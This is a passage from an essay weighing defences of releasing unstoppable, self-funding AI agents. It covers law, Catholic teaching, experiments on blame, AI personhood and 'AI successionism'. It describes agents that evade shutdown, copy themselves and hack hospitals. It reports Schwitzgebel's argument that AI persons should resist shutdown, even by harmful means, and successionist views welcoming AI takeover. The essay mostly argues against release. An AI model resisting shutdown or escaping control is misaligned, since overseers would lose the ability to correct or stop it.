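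Someone who publishes an agent's code has a better claim to have only enabled harm than someone who launches the agent. If Nora posts her code and a stranger launches it, the harm depends on the choice of a person who could have refused. Her blame then depends mostly on how likely she thought a launch was and whether the code had a legitimate use. Someone who sends money to a running agent that he knows has been stealing is in a worse moral position than Nora, because he is prolonging a harm already under way.

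Enabling a wrong can still be very serious. Handing a gun to a man who has just said he will kill his wife is far worse than slightly hurting someone yourself. St. Joan Church's *Mercy and Sin* reprints part of the Catholic Church's list of ways people share in other people's sins, which includes ordering, advising, praising or approving the sin, protecting those who commit it, and failing to disclose or hinder it when there is a duty to do so. If an agent could sin, Max would share in its sin by ordering it to hack, but it presumably can't, so the hacking is Max's own sin.

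### Experiments on blame

Ordinary people do not always assign blame as philosophers recommend. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave 347 participants a story about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new kind of fertiliser. The system's level of ability varied between participants. Many were willing to blame the system, especially if they thought it knew of the risk. When the system was more sophisticated, they seemed to shift more of the blame to it from its human user.

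If people react to releases in the same way, they might perversely put the least blame on the person who releases the most capable agent, even though she takes the greatest risk with other people's lives. But the experiment used a fictional story whose user had not given up the means of stopping the machine. People might well be harsher on someone who had.

Other studies suggest that humans will still get most of the blame. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research in which participants judged people and AI systems for the same action and typically blamed the people more. In studies by Lima and colleagues, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and wanted to punish them, but doubted that punishment would deter the systems or serve as retribution. Most were also unwilling to let an AI system own anything that a court could take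 away.

People can want to punish a machine so much that they will accept a loss to do it. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a common fund. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the program would get less, although they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which legal punishment fails to give victims what they want. They cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that people cannot simply choose to be satisfied by a developer's punishment when they feel that a robot hurt them. A self-sovereign agent would make this worse, because victims could not have the satisfaction of seeing it destroyed. They might direct extra anger at the releaser or feel that no sentence she receives is enough, but neither reaction would show how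 much blame she deserves.

### What would make it a grave sin

Ball suggested that people may come to see such releases as "grave sins", a term with a fairly exact meaning in Catholic teaching. According to the Vatican's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, a sin is mortal, the most serious kind, when it concerns a grave matter and the person commits it with full knowledge and deliberate consent. If any of these three conditions is missing, the sin is venial, or lesser.

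The Ten Commandments specify grave matter, and they include the bans on killing, stealing and fraud. Some grave sins are worse than others, as murder is worse than theft. Catholic teaching on the commandment against killing also forbids exposing anyone to mortal danger without a grave reason, a rule much like an endangerment offence. Releasing an agent for the sake of an artwork, when it might take over hospital computers, would very probably break that rule.

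The other two conditions resemble the mental element of a crime. Malice, the deliberate choice of evil, makes a sin gravest, much as purpose is the most culpable state of mind in the Model Penal Code. Unintentional ignorance can reduce or remove guilt, as an honest mistake often does in law. Feigned ignorance increases guilt, whereas the legal rule on wilful blindness only treats the person as if she had known the facts. Outside pressure and mental illness can reduce guilt in both systems.

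A defendant can usually be convicted of a crime without knowing that her act was illegal, but a mortal sin requires her to know that it was sinful. This gives a releaser only a limited excuse, because the Vatican's catechism presumes that everyone knows the basic principles of morality. Nora could plead that she didn't know what her agent was likely to do, but not that she didn't know stealing was wrong.

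Max would meet all three conditions if he knew that his agent might cripple a hospital, and so would an artist who understood the danger and went ahead because of it. Irene would probably meet them too, because she freely launched her agent expecting it to hack, even though she did not want it to. A man who sincerely believes that mathematics cannot hurt anyone may lack full knowledge, in which case his sin would be venial even though the act was grave. His ignorance counts against him if he has made himself believe this so that he can go ahead.

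The Church also separates the act from the person more sharply than a court can. According to the catechism, people may judge that an act is a grave offence, but must leave judgment of the person to God. A Catholic could therefore say that releasing an unstoppable agent is gravely wrong without claiming to know how guilty Nora is. God may forgive her if she repents, even if her agent is still running. Repentance would oblige her to do what she can to repair the harm, for example by helping investigators.

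Recent Vatican texts on AI leave little room for shifting blame to a machine. In *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, two Vatican departments wrote that only the human, not the machine, is truly a moral agent. They accepted that AI systems may follow paths nobody can reconstruct and that people may lose some control over them. But they held that these systems still pursue goals humans have given them, and that people who use AI to carry out a task are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated".

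That principle fits someone who releases an agent well, although the note mostly discusses AI that helps people make decisions. Unlike most managers who delegate a task, Nora kept no way to take back the power she gave the agent to earn, spend and copy itself. On the Vatican's reasoning, she therefore remains answerable for how the agent uses that power. Someone who thinks AI systems could one day be moral agents would reject the premise, but could still accept that a person answers for the power she hands over.

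Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching that the Vatican released on May 25, 2026. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports his warning that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power and weakens truth. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* points out that an encyclical carries more authority for Catholics than the 2025 note did. Leo's worry about concentrated power applies most obviously to large companies, but a person who releases such an agent alone also exercises extraordinary power over others, if only for the moment it takes to start the agent.

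## Moral defences of releasing such an agent

The people Dean Ball met gave him two reasons for releasing agents: that computation can never be unsafe, and that a release would be performance art. Philosophers and AI researchers have made more serious arguments that a releaser could use, although most of them were writing about other topics.

### Harmless mathematics

A defender of the release could argue that a running program only turns some numbers into others, and that harm comes later, when a bank pays out on those numbers or a hospital's server deletes a file. On this view, the bank and the hospital should take the precautions, since they connected their systems to the internet and decide what those systems accept.

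Programs do harm only through the things they are connected to, and better security would prevent much of that harm, but releasing an agent includes connecting it. Nora gave hers a wallet and internet access, which a calculation on paper doesn't have. Armand-Delille could have defended releasing his rabbit virus in the same way, by calling it mere chemistry.

How far the belief excuses a releaser depends on what he believes. If he honestly thinks that no program could make a hospital lose its records, he is unaware of the risk and so is negligent at most. But few people who can build such an agent would think that. A releaser is more likely to know that his agent might wipe the records, but to think that the hospital should bear that risk because it should have had better security. His opinion that the risk was acceptable would not excuse him under the Model Penal Code, because recklessness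 depends on how a law-abiding person would have acted in his situation.

A prosecutor should ask what the person who released the agent expected it to be able to do, not whether he thinks AI is unsafe. Someone who boasts that his agent can rent servers and earn a living online can hardly claim that it cannot affect anything outside a computer.

### Dangerous art

An artist could argue that people ignore warnings about AI until they see the danger for themselves, and that an agent on a closed network in a gallery would only reassure them. Other artists have used real danger. In 1971 Chris Burden had a friend shoot him in the arm with a rifle, and a fake shooting would have been a different and weaker work.

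Burden agreed to be shot, though, while a swarm would endanger strangers who had not consented. The public has also already seen a demonstration in the break-ins of 2026.

The artistic motive also makes the releaser's legal position worse. If the work depends on the danger being real, her description of the work is evidence that she knew about the risk. She would have to argue that the art justified that risk, and few juries would accept that an exhibition justified endangering a hospital's records. An artist who thought her swarm was a harmless joke might not be reckless, but then she could not claim that the danger gave the work its value.

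### If someone will do it anyway

Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable and that no regulation will prevent them. Someone considering releasing one could conclude from this that one more release would change very little.

Ball also suspects that releasing such agents on purpose may be a grave sin, so he does not draw that conclusion. He concludes instead, in Hyperdimensional, that people should prepare, perhaps by having more open-weight models to defend themselves with. One reader replied that it was outrageous for people at AI companies to keep calling the outcome inevitable, as though they could stop endangering humanity only if somebody else made them.

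The inevitability argument fails for most of the harm, because a second agent robs different victims from the first. A pickpocket still harms the person whose wallet he takes, even if the city would have other pickpockets without him. Extra agents may also make existing ones behave worse by adding to the competition that Ball expects to drive down agents' pay. One more agent would have little effect on the others, but a large swarm might push many of them towards crime.

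The argument is stronger when any one of several releases would be enough to cause the disaster. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but if that were an excuse, neither would have wronged him. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Criminal courts likewise treat both shooters as causes of the death, although neither passes the "but for" test.

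Some philosophers think that only the difference an act makes can matter, and they may reject Parfit's conclusion. But Nora's case is not like the shooters', because nobody else has fired yet. Suppose four other people might release a similar agent, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that at least one of them does it within ten years is

$$1 - 0.9^{40} \approx 98.5\%.$$

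Someone else will almost certainly release such an agent eventually. But if Nora holds off, there is a 66% chance that the world will still have no such agent after one year, and a 43% chance after two. If she launches hers today, both chances fall to zero.

Even if someone would eventually release such an agent anyway, that doesn't excuse releasing one now, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually doesn't excuse murder. Two years without such agents would give hospitals time to secure their computers, legislatures time to pass a law, and somebody time to start on the identity system for agents that Ball wants.

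The best version of the inevitability defence is that waiting makes things worse, because agents released later will run on stronger models. On this view, Nora should release a weak one now so that society can learn to deal with it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. But an agent with an off switch would teach people nearly as much. A weak agent also might not stay weak, because an agent that can download software and rent servers could move to a better model when one became available.

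Nora might also say that if she doesn't release an agent, somebody worse will. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons and knows that a more zealous man will take it if he refuses. Whether or not George should take the job, doing so would at least keep the other man out of it. But Nora's launch wouldn't stop a worse person from releasing another agent the next day.

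### The interests of the AI

Some releasers might say that they are acting for the agent's sake. If an AI could have a life of its own, a person who kept the power to end it at any moment would look like a slave owner. The best support for this view comes from a draft paper by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*. He calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, aligned if its goals match human goals, and a person if it has moral standing similar to a human being's. His argument has two premises:

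- Safe and aligned AI systems cannot reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression.
- Any AI system with humanlike moral standing should be able to do so.

It follows that no AI system with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. Schwitzgebel defends the second by appealing to the value of self-respect. He discusses Klara, a robot in a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro, who would gladly die to make life modestly better for the girl she serves. This makes nobody in the story unhappy, including Klara. But Schwitzgebel thinks her makers built a slave who could not even want to be free. He argues that it would be strange for a person to respect everybody except herself.

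He contrasts Klara with a custodian at his university who enjoys a modest job and has never wanted a grander one. A robot that chose such a life for similar reasons would respect itself. It would also be neither safe nor aligned, because it would quit if conditions got bad and would not give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it.

Schwitzgebel expects classical utilitarians to disagree with him, because a world full of delighted servants would contain a lot of pleasure and little suffering. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended making such servants, comparing them to people who are content to wash dishes for a living.

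In an earlier paper, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) answer Petersen partly by looking at where the servants' desires come from. They imagine two conscious space probes that fly into the Sun to collect data and die happily. Engineers built the first to want this from its first moment. The second grew up with robot parents, went to school and slowly decided to become a solar scientist. The two may end up identical except for their memories, but the second chose its mission much more freely. They therefore recommend that an AI with a humanlike ability to reflect on its values should have time to explore other values and perhaps change its own.

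#### When the argument applies

This applies only if the AI is a person. Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that personhood requires consciousness, or at least the potential for it. The other requirements depend on the moral theory. Utilitarians look for the capacity for pleasure and suffering, while rights theorists look for something like the ability to reason about one's own long-term interests.

Nora's agent gives little evidence of either. Paying for servers and avoiding shutdown do not show that it is conscious, since an agent may do both just to achieve its objective.

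Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will settle within twenty years what gives a being moral standing or how to tell whether an AI has it. Schwitzgebel and Garza advise against creating AIs whose moral standing is in doubt. People who treat such an AI as a person may let humans die in a fire to save robots that feel nothing, while people who treat it as a thing may enslave or kill somebody. Releasing an agent that can copy itself makes this dilemma much worse, because there could soon be thousands of possible persons, and nobody could help them if they turned out to be suffering.

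#### Different design or release?

If Nora's agent is definitely a person, Schwitzgebel's argument counts against designing it to accept whatever is done to it. He thinks AI persons should be inclined to resist shutdown, even by harmful means "if the situation warrants". This does not imply that nobody should be able to stop them whatever they do. Human beings are free, but the police may still stop a man who is attacking a hospital. The argument supports designing AI persons that can refuse orders and giving them legal protection against arbitrary shutdown.

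Nora has also treated her agent badly by Schwitzgebel and Garza's standards. She gave it a single goal and no time to consider others, because it has to find paid work immediately or stop running. In their earlier *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), they argue that people would probably owe extra duties to an AI person they had created. Giving up control of such an AI does not necessarily set it free, just as leaving a newborn at a bus station with some cash does not free the child.

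The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) thinks that making an AI person would be wrong even if the maker's only purpose for it were to live freely, because nobody has a right to impose a purpose on another person. This may be too strict, since parents also hope that their children will live freely. Unlike parents, though, Nora designed her agent's basic goals when she told it to keep itself running.

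The defence is most persuasive when a company already holds and mistreats an AI that is a person, in a country whose courts refuse to hear its case. Helping it escape would be something like helping a slave escape, and the fact that this was illegal would not settle whether it was wrong. But the rescuer would need strong evidence that the AI was a person, and on Schwitzgebel's own account that evidence may not exist for decades. The rescuer might also have a safer option that isn't possible with a human prisoner. They could save a copy of the AI and keep it switched off until a court or legislature was willing to protect it.

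Schwitzgebel would make an exception to his rule if creating a safe and aligned AI person were the only way to save humanity. He and Garza also concede that an AI free to choose its own values might be more dangerous to human existence, and that it might be wise never to create one.

### Letting AI succeed humanity

Vox describes "AI successionists" as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it is wrong to restrain AI or align it with human values, even if humans go extinct. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes this definition but objects that the label distracts from a larger group in Silicon Valley who want to replace humanity with transformed versions of themselves.

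Predicting that AI will succeed humanity is different from welcoming it, and neither amounts to saying that one person may bring it about without asking anybody. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, both predicts and welcomes succession. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably take over:

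- No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The fourth is the least certain, since the cleverest people seldom run countries, although humans did come to dominate less intelligent animals.

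Sutton regards the change from living things that reproduce without understanding how they work to intelligent beings that can design others as a great step in the history of the universe. He says people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as something horrifying. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

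The comparison with children does not help a releaser much, though she could quote the remark about the button. Parents spend years teaching a child, and the child grows up among police, courts and other people who can restrain it. Patel pointed out to Sutton that it would not be enough for AIs to be humanity's descendants, because people would rightly worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

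Sutton also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. Someone who releases an unstoppable agent to replace humanity imposes their own choice of future on everyone else.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, sets a higher standard for the AI that takes over. According to Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines a "worthy successor" as something that surpasses humanity as a whole in intelligence, abilities and staying power, and therefore in moral value. Faggella expects humans to fade out soon after AI reaches a general human level. He doubts they will have much control over this, but hopes they can arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

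Faggella's definition of a worthy successor moves too quickly from capability to moral value. A brilliant tyrant who is hard to kill has plenty of the first three qualities. Even so, the standard counts against most releases. Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* reports that he wants successors to be conscious and warns that companies are racing ahead recklessly. Nora's translation agent is plainly not a worthy successor. Releasing many agents would not select for worthy ones either, because the survivors would be those best at paying for servers and avoiding the police.

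Hugo de Garis, a former AI researcher, comes much closer to defending action without consent. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he divided people into Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines, and Terrans, who want to stop them. He predicted a war that would kill billions of people, but still sympathised with the Cosmists. A Cosmist who accepts those deaths will not be stopped by most people's objections. A releaser who wants AI to replace humanity against its will needs a view like this one to justify the release.

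That view puts one person's judgment about cosmic value above everyone else's lives, and the judgment could easily be wrong. It also gives no good reason to hurry. Humanity might never be able to take power back from an unworthy successor, and it could still hand over to a worthy one later. Waiting a century to find out whether a successor is worthy would be almost no delay on the timescale of galaxies.

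A more moderate argument for handing decisions to AIs is that they will make better ones than people. An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues this about many important subjects. It prefers AIs that can revise their values after careful reflection to AIs that lock in something like today's human values. It also considers the objection that handing over decisions would disenfranchise humans. A society could at least debate such a proposal and try it in stages, whereas Nora's neighbours would learn of her decision only after she had made it.

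Some people do not want AI to rule but have given up on preventing it. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that a superintelligence will end up ruling humanity, though he would have preferred otherwise. She objects that even hopeful visions of this future leave people little room to determine their own lives. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that believing in succession helps some AI builders resolve the tension between wanting to do good and doing dangerous work. This may explain the belief's appeal to them, but it does not show that the belief is false.

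### Protection from censorship and seizure

A government can close a newspaper by arresting its editor, and take a dissident's savings by ordering her bank to hand them over. It can do neither if a system that nobody can stop or override publishes the newspaper and holds the savings. This is the most attractive defence of building such systems, and people living under repressive governments have the most reason to make it.

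Richard Sutton's views on how to govern AI give some general support to releasing such an agent to help dissidents, though he was not discussing that use. In the abstract for his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" for both people and AI. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

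Most tools that protect people in this way have no goals of their own. Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, runs on thousands of volunteers' computers. Each volunteer can switch off her own, but no government can easily switch off all of them. A dissident can keep her savings in bitcoin by memorising a password. Tornado Cash's pools, which hide payments, follow the same fixed rules for everybody.

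A defender could reply that fixed tools are not enough, because censors keep finding new ways to block Tor and programmers have to keep responding. An agent could do that work day and night, moving a banned archive to new servers each time the police found the old ones, and no one could arrest it. This is a real advantage, but it comes from the agent's ability to adapt, and volunteers could run adaptable agents on their own machines and keep the power to shut them down.

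If volunteers would be in too much danger, the makers could divide the off switch among people in different countries. Suppose nine trustees each hold part of a key, and any five of them can shut the agent down. If a hostile government has an independent 10% chance of coercing each trustee, its chance of coercing five or more is about 0.09%, compared with 10% if one person held the whole key. The agent could also stop automatically unless five trustees renewed its permission every month, so it would not run forever after they died. The makers would have to prevent it from rewriting that rule, and the trustees might still make a bad decision, but somebody could shut the agent down if it began attacking hospitals.

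An agent that has to look after itself may also be a poor guardian. Ball expects some self-sovereign agents to search stolen and public data for secrets they can profit from, such as affairs or a person's hidden homosexuality. An agent that hosted a banned archive would know a lot about its readers. If it ran short of money, it might sell their names to the government that wanted them, which might pay more than any other buyer.
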